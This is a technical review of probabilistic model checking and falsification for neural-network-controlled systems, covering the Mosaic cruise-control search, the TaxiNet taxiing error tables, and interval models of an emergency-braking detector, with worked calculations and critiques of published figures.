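*Falsification* is the search for an input that makes a system violate a requirement. For the cruise control, the input is the lead car's behaviour over 50 seconds. A falsification program simulates a candidate input, computes the robustness value of the run and searches for another input with a lower value. A negative value means the run is a failure. Hill climbing, a common method, makes small changes to an input and keeps those that lower the value. It easily gets stuck at an input that no small change improves, even if a very different input would cause a crash.

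Xie and colleagues use the MDP to decide where hill climbing should start:

1. The program puts a number of random inputs in a queue.
2. It takes the first input and simulates the run. If the robustness value is negative, the search ends.
3. Otherwise, it takes the state that the run reached after five seconds and checks in the MDP whether the risk from there exceeds 80%. If so, the input joins the back of the queue as a starting point for later.
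4. Hill climbing proposes a changed input, which goes through the same simulation and check. After a fixed number of changes, the program returns to the front of the queue.

The program simulates every candidate, so the model only determines which of the unsuccessful ones deserve more attention. It has limited information for this, so two inputs that are identical for the first five seconds lead to the same state and get the same answer, even if the lead car later brakes hard in only one of them.

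The experiment covered 16 problems, each pairing a network with a requirement, with 30 trials per method on each problem. Some problems used a second requirement that allows a short violation if the system recovers in time. The competing methods were random search, an established falsification tool called Breach, and a variant of Mosaic. Mosaic had more successes than every other method on 9 of the 16 problems. Counting ties in which it needed fewer simulations, it did best on 13.

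### How much the model adds

These totals do not isolate the value of the MDP, because Mosaic also differs from Breach in its queue and its hill climbing. The variant is a fairer comparison because it uses the same program but refills the queue with random inputs instead of those the model flags. The table gives the number of successful trials out of 30 for five of the problems, all with the requirement used for the labels.

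| Network | Random search | Breach | Variant without the model | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, TD3 | 10 | 18 | 11 | 22 |
| Cruise, SAC | 6 | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| Cruise, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Fuel, supervised, 3 layers | 6 | 7 | 19 | 12 |
| Fuel, supervised, 4 layers | 8 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

The model doubled the number of successes with the TD3 network, from 11 to 22, but reduced them from 19 to 12 with the three-layer fuel network. Xie and colleagues suggest that Mosaic sometimes spends too long on suspicious regions, which would mean that the model had identified the wrong regions.

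Over all ten cruise-control problems, Mosaic succeeded in 144 of 300 trials and the variant in 112. This looks like a moderate benefit, but 30 trials per method are too few to show much on any single problem. If two methods were equally good and each succeeded about half the time, their totals would differ by eight or more in roughly one comparison out of twenty. The only cruise-control problem with a difference that large is the one with 22 successes against 11.

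Some of the published numbers are also suspect. For the three cruise networks trained with DDPG, SAC and TD3, the variant's average times and simulation counts on the first requirement are identical to Mosaic's on the second. For example, 560.4 seconds and 90.6 simulations appear in both places. Different methods tested on different requirements are very unlikely to produce identical averages three times, so this is probably a copying error. The variant's 11 successes with the TD3 network are in one of the duplicated entries.

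That leaves the four problems with supervised cruise networks and the two fuel problems in the table. On these six, Mosaic succeeded in 94 of 180 trials and the variant in 85, a difference that chance could easily produce. Mosaic's successful trials needed fewer simulations in five of the six problems but took more time in all six. So the model may well help, but the evidence is much weaker than "best in 13 of 16" suggests.

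### Guiding a search and certifying safety

A search can tolerate a poor model because each failure it reports has occurred in a simulation. Wrongly flagging an input wastes some simulations, and overlooking a dangerous region may cause the search to miss a failure, but neither error produces a false report. The simulator can differ from the real car, but the MDP adds no further error to a confirmed failure.

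Recent work uses this tolerance to save time, running the stand-in model instead of the simulator for most candidates. In a drone example from *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025), a simplified model completes a run in under half a second, compared with more than 24 seconds for the full simulation. Some of the failures the simplified model finds may not exist in the original system. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes an earlier method that checks for these by repeating each failing run on the original system and correcting the model whenever the two disagree.

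A search for failures can be guided well without a model of the system. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026), a language model proposed the inputs, using signal names and earlier simulation results. One requirement was that a car's speed not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Releasing the throttle partway gave a peak of 119.6, while full throttle throughout gave 120.2, a confirmed failure. On 14 of 21 standard requirements, this method needed fewer simulations on average than the specialised tools, several of which learn a model of the system. The language model supplied no accident probabilities, so success in guiding a search is poor evidence that a model's probabilities are right.

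A safety certificate relies on the model's answer without a simulation to check it. If the MDP gives a maximum risk of 1%, any error in its cells or probabilities carries over into the certified figure. A search that finds no violation doesn't establish safety either. Random search and Breach found no violation by the DDPG cruise controller in 60 trials between them, but Mosaic found one in 4 of its 30 trials. The model's answer also goes unchecked when an alarm stays silent, because the car keeps driving and nobody checks whether the alarm was needed.

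In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) stress that a guarantee holds only for the model and may fail if the real system behaves differently. They propose a second kind of alarm, which goes off when the model no longer fits. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the model at every step. The bets must be set so that the gambler can't expect to gain under any probability the model allows. The alarm goes off if the money reaches 20 units. If the model is correct, the chance of this is at most 5%, however long the system runs.

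In one of their examples, the model gives a robot a 65% to 85% chance of moving right when it tries to. A bet that multiplies the money by 1.1 if the robot succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails is fair under the model, because it multiplies the money on average by at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. If wind raises the real chance to 95%, the money grows by about 4.5% per attempt in the long run and reaches 20 units after roughly 70 attempts.

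This test suits interval models. Kurečka and colleagues point out that an engineer would learn little from applying it to a model with a single learned value for each probability, because such values are almost never exactly right and an alarm is nearly certain to be justified. Mosaic's relative counts are single learned values.

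## An aircraft taxiing by camera: replacing the vision network with its error table

Mosaic learns the whole model from simulated runs, including physics that an engineer could have written down. In a system that steers by camera, the physics and the controller are often easier to model than the network's output on images that nobody has taken yet. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this difficulty by leaving the images out of the model.

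The study concerns an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer vision network, TaxiNet, takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and returns two numbers, the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses these two numbers to steer. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the line or point more than 35 degrees away from it.

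### From images to a table

Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the positions into five bins (far left, left, centre, right and far right), each 3.2 metres wide, and the headings into three, each about 23 degrees wide. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which the true position and heading were known, and counted how often the network put each true bin in each of the possible bins. Such a table of counts is called a *confusion matrix*. Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities for the model. For the heading, they are:

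| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 |
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.304 | 0.675 | 0.021 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.107 | 0.377 | 0.516 |

The model replaces the camera and the network with a random draw from the row for the true heading. A second table does the same for position. If the aircraft is in the centre bin, for example, the draw gives "centre" with probability 0.842, "right" with 0.148 and "left" with 0.010.

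The controller and the aircraft's motion are also small tables. If the readings are "centre" and "heading left", the controller turns right. If the aircraft was actually centred and straight, that turn puts it in the right-hand position bin with a right-hand heading. The model has no nondeterministic choices, so it is a Markov chain. PRISM can analyse it over 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second, and a larger vision network would not change that time.

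Mosaic's counted transitions depend on where the simulated runs go. The error table avoids this because each row adds up to one, so the number of images per bin doesn't affect the probabilities. An engineer can therefore keep the same table after changing the controller, even if the aircraft then visits some bins more often. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) give this as a reason to estimate errors separately for each true state.

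### Two decisions by hand

The model is small enough to work through with a calculator. It includes no wind or uneven ground, so if the aircraft starts centred and straight, all the risk comes from the network misreading images. If the network read every image correctly, the aircraft would stay centred and straight forever.

At the first decision, the controller turns right if the network reads "centre" and "heading left", which has probability 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256. It also turns right if the network reads "left of centre" with a heading of straight or left, which adds 0.010 × 0.979 = 0.010. The total is 0.266, so an aircraft that needs no correction turns right about a quarter of the time. It turns left with probability 0.121 and otherwise goes straight.

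After the right turn, the aircraft is right of centre and heading right, and a second right turn would break the heading limit. The controller makes that turn if the network reads "centre" and "heading left", with probability 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.0363, or "left of centre" with a heading of straight or left, which adds 0.0005. The chance of a violation at the second decision is therefore

0.266 × 0.0368 = 0.0098,

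or about 1%. Two left turns in a row would also break the limit, but they add only about 0.000005, because TaxiNet almost never misses a left-hand heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the position of the camera may explain why it does so much better on that side.

Leaving the taxiway takes at least three decisions, such as a mistaken right turn followed by two failures to correct it. The same tables give that sequence a probability of 0.0091.

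### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a version in which a run-time check on values inside TaxiNet rejects some images before the controller receives the result. A program searched a separate set of 5,554 images for combinations of these values that always occurred with an error of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One such combination covered 755 images. If a new image produces one of the selected combinations, the system discards the image and takes another.

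Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the check. On these, the network puts the heading in the correct bin 76% of the time, up from 70%, and the position 66% of the time, up from 62%. Repeating the calculation with the tables for accepted images lowers the probability of a heading violation at the second decision from 0.0098 to 0.0043, and the probability of leaving the taxiway at the third from 0.0091 to 0.0040. Both fall by more than half because an accident takes several mistakes in a row, so the modest gains in accuracy multiply.

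After ten rejections in a row, the system enters a fail-safe state. In the model, each new image fails the check with probability 0.179, regardless of earlier results, so the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But the system takes the second image from the same spot moments after the first, so if the first failed because of a shadow across the line, the second will probably fail too. In the extreme case where the cause never goes away, the system would enter the fail-safe state on 17.9% of its readings.

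### How precise the probabilities are

The probabilities are estimated from a finite number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used a program called FACT to compute confidence intervals for the accident risk. FACT first derives a formula for the risk with the estimated probabilities as unknowns, like the product above but much longer. It then uses the counts to calculate a range for each unknown, and finds the smallest and largest risk the formula gives within those ranges.

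The formulas grow so fast that FACT could not finish within two hours when the step limit was set above 4. In the published model, the aircraft stops moving when the step counter reaches its limit, so a limit of 4 covers only three decisions, the fewest in which the aircraft can leave the taxiway.

To get that far, Păsăreanu and colleagues had to leave out every misreading that did not occur in the data. For example, TaxiNet never read a left-hand heading as a right-hand one in 2,101 images, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%. At that rate, the risk from two left turns would rise from 0.000005 to about 0.0001, which is still small compared with 0.0098. FACT's results agree with this, since its intervals were almost the same with and without the missing transitions in the one case it could compute both ways.

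An error in the published code may matter more. The listing for FACT without the run-time check has two counts for the centre position in the wrong order. There, the network places an aircraft on the centre line to the left in 604 images and to the right in 40, but the error table gives 40 left and 604 right. Correcting the order raises the chance of a heading violation at the second decision by half, to 0.0147. The mistake may be only in the appendix, but the intervals are worth checking before reuse.

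Sampling error is fairly small here. Most of the 0.0098 depends on how often the network classifies a right-hand heading as left, which it did in 211 of 1,972 images. A 95% interval for that rate is about 9.3% to 12.1%, assuming the images are independent. If they came in groups of ten nearly identical frames, the interval would be about three times as wide.

### Wide bins and separate tables

The bins are very coarse for an aircraft. "Straight" covers every heading between about −11.7 and 11.7 degrees, and in the model an aircraft that is centred and straight stays centred until it turns. A real aircraft pointing 11 degrees right would drift almost 2 metres sideways for every 10 metres it rolled, and would soon leave the centre bin. The model also leaves out speed. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a finer version of the task, with turns of 5 degrees and a heading limit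 of 20, which shows how much freedom the modeller has. The error rate can also vary inside a bin, and Cleaveland and colleagues point out that the confidence intervals don't cover this.

The model also simplifies by drawing the position error and the heading error separately. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that a joint table would be more precise. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) built joint tables from the same images and printed part of them, so readers can test whether the two errors are independent.

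The assumption that position and heading errors are independent is very accurate for an aircraft that is centred and straight. Of the 2,172 such images where TaxiNet got the position right, it also got the heading right in 1,463 (67.4%), and the separate heading table predicts 67.5%. The assumption is badly wrong for an aircraft that is straight but left of the line. When TaxiNet mistook such an aircraft for a centred one, it read the heading as "left" in 804 of 1,056 images (76%), while the separate table predicts 30%.

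This pair of mistakes does no harm, because the readings "centre" and "heading left" lead to a right turn, which the controller would also make if it knew the aircraft was left of the line. So the separate tables probably make the model too pessimistic about this position. They could make it too optimistic about other positions, and there is no way to tell without the full joint table.

*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) studied the same independence assumption for a vision model that estimates several features of a scene, where one disturbance can corrupt many of those estimates at once. Treating the errors as independent gave very inaccurate probabilities for individual scenes, and under heavy disturbance the most probable scene was correct in as few as 3.8% of cases. A method that kept a set of plausible scenes still included the true one in 84% to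 98% of cases, though the sets were up to 4.6 times the necessary size. TaxiNet's controller lacks that protection because it acts on a single reading.

### Misreadings that repeat

The most doubtful assumption is that the network's errors are independent from one step to the next. Successive images of a taxiway look much alike, so if the network makes an error on one, it is likely to make an error on the next.

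The hand calculation shows what this can do. The accident requires the network to read a straight heading as left, with probability 0.304, and then a right-hand heading as left, with probability 0.107. If the errors are independent, both happen with probability 0.304 × 0.107 = 0.033. Now suppose that both have the same cause, such as a line of tyre marks that stays in view, and that the second mistake occurs only in runs where the first one did. Both then happen with probability 0.107. Keeping the position errors independent as before, the risk becomes

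0.852 × 0.340 × 0.107 = 0.031,

where 0.852 and 0.340 are the chances that the two position readings allow the wrong turns. This is three times the original figure. At the other extreme, if the second mistake never followed the first, the risk would be below 0.001. The error table is exactly the same in all three cases, so on its own it can't distinguish a risk of 3% from one of less than 0.1%.

The gap widens when an accident requires a longer run of mistakes. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software drops the vehicle after the detector misses it 9 times in a row, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. Suppose the detector misses the vehicle in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in every frame of a given run of 14 is 0.1¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion. Suppose instead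 that a miss follows a miss 90% of the time and follows a successful detection one time in 90. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but the chance of missing all 14 frames is 0.1 × 0.9¹³ = 0.025, or about 1 in 40.

Correlation doesn't always increase risk. If a single miss were enough to cause an accident, independent errors would be worse, because they would produce at least one miss in 88% of 20-frame runs, versus 27% for clustered errors. But a control loop that corrects itself at every step usually recovers from isolated mistakes, so the independent model is likely to be too optimistic for it.

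Lighting is one persistent cause of error for TaxiNet. Watson and colleagues split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and found that the network put the heading in the correct bin for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. On dark images, it classified a centred, straight aircraft as "centre, heading left" more often than it classified it correctly. They then computed the worst-case probability that the aircraft would violate either limit within 40 steps, assuming at least a 90% probability that it started centred and straight.

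| Lighting over the 40 steps | Worst-case chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark after 20 steps | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright after 20 steps | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 0.307 |

The last row corresponds to the assumption behind using a single error table for all images. Judging by TaxiNet's overall accuracy, about 57% of the images were dark. If 57% of runs were dark throughout and the rest bright throughout, the average risk would be roughly 0.33, not much higher than 0.307. But the single table doesn't show that dark runs are about 18 times as dangerous as bright ones, and an airport could act on that by using the system only in good light. Watson and colleagues warn that these absolute numbers come from a very simplified aircraft.

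When the order of light and dark isn't known in advance, the analysis leaves it open, much as an MDP leaves choices open. For suitable starting conditions, the risk over k segments of 20 steps is provably at most 1 − (1 − 0.306)ᵏ, whatever the order. This bound is safe but soon stops being useful, since it reaches 67% after three segments.

Within each kind of lighting, the errors are still independent from step to step. Letting the error probabilities depend on the previous reading as well as the true state would be a more thorough remedy. With 15 combinations of position and heading, that table would have 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries, and the present data set would provide about three images for each. The images would also have to come in sequences. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the aircraft with a small wheeled robot that carries a camera,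 also with 15 states. Driving such a robot along a line and recording successive readings would be an inexpensive way to measure how often mistakes repeat.

### Using past readings

A system can guard against a single misreading by also considering earlier readings. Scarbro and Mangal build a *shield*, a program that blocks unsafe commands while the system is running, and test it on a TaxiNet model among others. The shield tracks the probability of each true state, given all the readings and commands so far. It puts an interval around each entry of the error table and allows a command only if it is sufficiently likely to be safe for every set of probabilities within those intervals. The error rates may change from one step to the next as long as they stay within their intervals.

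This protects against an inaccurate table, but not against strongly correlated errors. In the tyre-mark example, the chance of a second mistake after the first is 0.107 / 0.304 = 35%, far outside an interval of about 9% to 12%. Using the history can even make matters worse. If an aircraft keeps the same heading and the network outputs "left" three times, each reading favours left over right by 0.957 / 0.107, or about 9 to 1. Treating the readings as independent multiplies these ratios to about 700 to 1. If one shadow caused all three readings, they provide little more evidence than a single reading.

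Scarbro and Mangal report that their shields improve safety over existing ones in their experiments. The version with a guarantee works only on the smaller models, so on the largest they use a sampling method without a guarantee.

### Choosing a controller to suit the errors

An engineer can use the error table to design a controller as well as to judge a fixed one. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) designs controllers this way with DeepDECS, a method that several of the TaxiNet researchers helped to develop.

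One DeepDECS example is a mobile robot that may meet another moving robot between two waypoints. A network predicts whether they are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go or wait. DeepDECS first splits the test data by whether a run-time check passes, for example whether the network's confidence is at least 80%, and makes a separate error table for each part. When the robots were not on a collision course, the network's predictions were right 95% of the time if they passed this check and 50% if they failed. DeepDECS then adds both tables to a Markov chain of the journey and searches for the probabilities of waiting in each situation that make the journey as quick as possible while keeping the probability of no collision at 0.9 or higher.

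The gain comes from treating confident and doubtful predictions differently. Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding another check can never make the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore its result. When they searched for controllers assuming that the network's predictions were always correct, they found only two that appeared to meet the robot's requirement, and none in a second example, a system that alerts inattentive drivers.

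These guarantees hold only as long as the test data represent what the system meets in use, and the TaxiNet study makes the same assumption. The assumption can fail, as in Calinescu and colleagues' example of a vision system trained in summer and used in snow. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) includes a worked example with a similar robot. The network at first recognises 95% of collision courses, and the model gives a 93.5% chance of avoiding a collision. After the inputs change, the network recognises only 8%, and the chance of avoiding a collision with the same controller drops to 78.8%.

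Another simulation, of about 150,000 steps, used a network trained on too narrow a range of situations. Without correction, the robot met the safety requirement 78.6% of the time, less often than a robot whose network guessed at random (81.2%). Retraining the network whenever its accuracy fell, and then recomputing the error table and the controller, raised the 78.6% to 90.5%.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, present a way to check whether the old model still applies in a new environment before anyone relies on it. They build an interval MDP from data collected in one environment and compute an upper limit on the risk. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. This gives a two-part guarantee, such as "with 95%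 probability the model still applies, and if it does, the risk is at most 2%". For an aircraft, this would mean measuring its true position and heading during trial runs in the new conditions, since the camera images alone don't show when the network is wrong.

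## Emergency braking with an object detector: choosing the size of the cells

The taxiing model used a single error rate for each bin. In a study of emergency braking, Cleaveland and colleagues replaced it with a range that allows for limited data and for variation inside the bin. They also rebuilt their model with bins of many widths and compared each version with the system itself. Their study is the clearest measurement so far of how bin size affects fidelity. The version in the proceedings of the 2025 Allerton Conference has a new title, *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking*.

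### A car that brakes only on a detection

A car drives towards a stationary obstacle and must stop before it is 5 metres away. An object detector checks each camera image for an obstacle, and the controller brakes only when the detector reports one, so the car can lose a time step of braking when the detector misses the obstacle. In one experiment the car starts 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, so it has 45 metres in which to stop. It can do so by braking immediately at a steady rate of about 4.4 metres per second squared. If the detector misses the obstacle for the first second, the car has only 25 metres left in which to stop and must brake at 8.0 metres per second squared, which is close to the most that ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road.

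When the detector reports the obstacle, the controller uses the distance d and the speed v to compute the time to collision at the present speed, d/v, and a warning index, (d − v²/2a) / 2v, where a is the car's maximum deceleration. The numerator of the index is the distance left over after a full-power stop, and the denominator is the distance the car covers in 2 seconds, which this system treats as a typical human reaction time. The controller brakes fully if both quantities have fallen to their thresholds, lightly if only one has, and not at all if neither has.

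The physics and the controller are simple enough to write down, so Cleaveland and colleagues turn them into an MDP without probabilities. Its choices cover the different positions and speeds within a cell, as in the earlier example of two positions in one cell. They model the detector separately, with an interval for the probability of detection in each distance bin. Combining the two models gives an interval MDP, from which PRISM computes the minimum and maximum probability of stopping in time. The distance bins don't have to line up with the cells of the physical model, so an engineer can change the bin width without changing the cells.

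### One interval for each bin

Building the detector's part takes three steps:

1. Divide the range of distances into bins.
2. In each bin, count the images in which the detector found the obstacle, and compute a confidence interval for the detection probability.
3. Fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives a detection probability for every distance, to all the images together. Then extend each bin's interval at both ends by the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in that bin.

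The confidence intervals are Clopper-Pearson intervals. Suppose a bin contains 100 images with 50 detections. The lower end of the 95% interval is the detection probability at which 50 or more detections would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the probability at which 50 or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. The interval is 0.398 to 0.602. With 500 detections in 1,000 images, it is 0.469 to 0.531, about a third as wide, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of images.

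*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares several ways of computing such intervals. Hoeffding's inequality, the usual choice in this field, gives 0.364 to 0.636 for the same 100 images. Its difference from the Clopper–Pearson interval is larger for rare events. If the detector misses the obstacle in 1 image out of 100, the upper limit on the miss rate is 5.5% with Clopper–Pearson and 14.6% with Hoeffding's inequality. Without a correction, the popular Wilson interval reaches its stated confidence only on average over all possible probabilities, so Scarbro and Mangal avoid it in their shields and accept wider intervals.

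A 95% interval for each bin is still too weak for a model with many bins, because with 50 bins, two or three of the intervals could easily miss the true value. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore divide the error allowance by the number of bins. To be 95% sure that all 50 intervals are right, they would give each one an allowance of 0.1%, which makes it a 99.9% interval. The chances of error then add up to at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. For 50 detections in 100 images, the 99.9% interval is 0.336 to 0.664, only about 60% wider than the 95% interval, although its error allowance is 50 times smaller.

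Dividing the error allowance more cleverly gains little. Meggendorfer and colleagues show that each estimate can have a slightly larger allowance if the estimates are independent, but with 50 bins it rises only from 0.1% to 0.1025%. They also point out that a choice with two outcomes needs only one interval, because the probability of a miss is one minus the probability of a detection. This simplifies the analysis of a braking detector but not of TaxiNet, which could place the aircraft in any of five position bins.

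The division is easy to get wrong. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) divides the allowed chance of error by the number of uncertain transitions in the model. The procedure printed by Peper and colleagues divides it only by the number of possible readings, not by the number of cells as well. Their model of a car climbing a hill has 1,008 cells and 11 possible readings, so a 5% allowance leaves each interval with a 0.45% chance of being wrong. With up to 11,088 intervals, as many as 50 could be wrong on average, so the procedure doesn't establish 95% confidence in the whole model.

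### Scarce data in small bins, variation in large ones

Suppose an engineer has 5,000 images, 100 for every metre between 0 and 50. Suppose also that the true detection probability follows the curve from the first experiment by Cleaveland and colleagues,

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))),

where x is the distance in metres. This detector finds the obstacle 97% of the time at very short range, half the time at 35 metres and 18% of the time at 50 metres. The table gives the intervals near 35 metres for three bin widths, with an overall confidence of 95%. It assumes a detection in half of each bin's images and a fitted curve that equals the true one.

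| Bin | Images | Confidence for this bin | Interval from the counts | Change in the curve | Widened interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 36 m | 100 | 99.9% | 0.336–0.664 | 0.025 | 0.311–0.689 |
| 34 to 36 m | 200 | 99.8% | 0.390–0.610 | 0.050 | 0.340–0.660 |
| 30 to 40 m | 1,000 | 99% | 0.459–0.541 | 0.245 | 0.214–0.786 |

In the 1-metre bin, most of the interval's width comes from having only 100 images. In the 10-metre bin, 1,000 images determine the average quite precisely, but the true probability runs from 0.62 at the near end to 0.38 at the far end, and the interval from the counts contains neither value. With 100,000 images, the interval would shrink to about 0.496 to 0.504 and cover even less of this variation. The interval can be widened to cover all of it, but it is then much wider than the interval for the 1-metre bin.

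The 2-metre bin does best of the three, and a rough formula shows why. When the detection probability is near one-half, the width of the final interval is about

z / √(ρw) + 2sw,

where w is the width of the bin, ρ the number of images per metre, s the slope of the curve, and z a number that depends on the confidence level (about 3.1 here). Wider bins reduce the sampling term on the left and increase the variation term on the right. The sum is smallest when w = (z / (4s√ρ))^(2/3), which comes to 2.1 metres for 100 images per metre and a slope of 0.025.

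Eight times as many images would halve both the best bin width and the width of the resulting interval. Halving the interval for an estimate of a single proportion takes only four times as much data. If the engineer divided speed into bins as well as distance, halving the interval would take 16 times as much data, because every cell would shrink in two directions.

Loose intervals matter more when an accident takes several misses. Suppose a crash requires five misses in a row at about 35 metres. If the misses are independent, the true chance of a crash is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The interval from the 2-metre bin puts that chance between 0.5% and 12.5%, and the interval from the 10-metre bin puts it between 0.04% and 30%.

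### The theorem and its condition

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with at least the chosen confidence, the true probability of stopping in time lies between the smallest and largest values computed from the model. If L and H are the lowest and highest true detection probabilities in a bin, the bin's average detection probability lies between them. A confidence interval that contains this average will therefore also contain L and H once it is extended at both ends by at least H − L. Dividing the error allowance among the bins ensures that this works for all of them at once, and the physical part of the model already includes every movement the car could make.

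The proof assumes that the widening is at least H − L, meaning that the fitted curve changes at least as much across the bin as the true probability does. Cleaveland and colleagues did not prove this assumption. They report that it largely held in their experiments and leave the theory to later work.

A detector could easily violate the condition. Suppose that between 19 and 21 metres the obstacle lines up with a lamp post behind it, and the detection probability falls from about 0.80 to 0.10. A logistic curve can only rise or only fall with distance, so it misses the dip. In a bin from 15 to 25 metres, the average would be about 0.67 and the curve would change by roughly 0.15. With 1,000 images, the lower end of the widened interval would be near 0.48, far above the true minimum of 0.10. Narrow bins are safer here because the dip would fill its own bin and show up in the counts.

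Because of the same weakness, the method doesn't use the fitted curve alone. Cleaveland and colleagues tried that and found that the curve's confidence interval contained the true probabilities too rarely, because it covers uncertainty about which logistic curve is right but not the possibility that the true probabilities don't follow a logistic curve. The full method uses the counts to place each interval and the curve only to decide how far to widen it.

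### A detector with known errors, then YOLO in a simulator

In the first experiment, a weighted coin with the probabilities p(x) above replaced the detector, so the true probabilities were known. The full method's range for the chance of stopping in time contained the observed rate at every bin width. Without the widening, the range contained it only when the bins were very small. A model that used plain proportions instead of confidence intervals behaved much like the unwidened one but gave narrower ranges, which came from the open choices in the physical part. The fitted curve alone did almost as well as the true probabilities, but this test was easy because the true probabilities also followed a logistic curve.

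Wide bins probably fail because a braking car can't recover the stopping distance it loses when the detector misses early. In the bin from 30 to 40 metres, the plain model gives a 50% chance of a miss at 40 metres, where the true chance is 62%. It overestimates the chance at 30 metres, but the two errors need not cancel, because by 30 metres the car has already lost some of its stopping distance.

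For the second experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues used YOLO11, an object-detection network, in the driving simulator CARLA. They built the models from about 181,000 perception data points, each pairing the true state with the detector's output, and then ran the complete braking system 500 times. The car crashed in 330 runs (66%), which gives a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.38 for the probability of stopping in time.

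The full method's range again contained the observed safety rate at every bin width. The version without widening did so only for small bins, and the version with plain proportions never did. The fitted curve alone did worse than in the first experiment because YOLO's detection rate doesn't follow a logistic curve exactly.

Xie and colleagues made no such comparison of accident probabilities for Mosaic. The result counts against plain proportions in particular. Spread over 50 bins, the 181,000 data points would give about 3,600 per bin, enough to estimate a proportion near one-half to within 0.03 at 99.9% confidence. With small bins and this much data, even plain proportions should have come close to the truth. Their failure with small bins may mean that the recorded images and the braking runs differed in some other way.

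### The price in loose ranges

A range can contain the right answer simply because it is wide, and Cleaveland and colleagues describe their bounds as quite conservative for the wider bins in the first experiment. The CARLA test also didn't require tight bounds, since a system with a crash rate of 66% is clearly unsafe. A braking system fit for sale would crash so rarely that 500 runs might show no crashes, and a model that guaranteed a 90% chance of stopping would then be correct but of little use.

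Peper and colleagues give numbers for how loose a guarantee can become. In their test, an agent crosses a square of 12 by 12 units to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of where the waypoint is. It succeeded in every recorded run under normal conditions. The success rate that the interval MDP could guarantee depended heavily on the size of the square tiles used as cells:

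| Side of a tile | Guaranteed chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 |

The jump between 0.8 and 0.75 suggests that the position of the tile borders matters as well as the size of the tiles. The last figure needs some caution, because the main experiment also used tiles of 0.5 and guaranteed only 0.69 to 0.84, depending on where the agent started. If the comparison of tile sizes used 200 readings per tile, as the main experiment did, it shows the benefit of smaller tiles but not the drawback of having less data for each.

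In the main experiment, every real run was consistent with the model, but only about a fifth of the model's transitions occurred in the real system. The worst case can also include the transitions that never occurred. Much of the looseness therefore comes from the physical part of the model, and better images would not remove it.

Better placement of the borders between cells might help. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by repeated variation and selection, to divide the states into regions, and lets the error allowance differ between regions. The method bounds the size of the perception error instead of the probability of a miss, and then computes all the states the system could reach. On a simulated car that climbs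 a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, the resulting sets were much smaller than those from a method whose error bounds vary only with time. However, when Cleaveland and colleagues compared bins of equal width with bins containing equal numbers of images in their first experiment, the choice made little or no difference. There may not be much to improve on a smooth one-dimensional curve.

### Images at 6 metres per second, braking from 20

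Cleaveland and colleagues collected the CARLA images on drives at a constant 6 metres per second, but the braking runs began at 20 metres per second. The detector's bins depend only on distance, so in the model, an obstacle 30 metres away is equally easy to detect at both speeds. In practice, detection may also depend on speed. Geng and colleagues mention blurred images at high speed as an example of an error that depends on the state. Hard braking also dips the front of a car and tilts its camera, which doesn't happen at constant speed.

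The widening can't make up for this, because the curve comes from the same images and contains no information about other speeds. Adding bins for speed would, but it would need much more data, as calculated above. A first check that needs less data would be to record the detector's output during the braking runs and see whether the detection rate at each distance falls within the model's interval.

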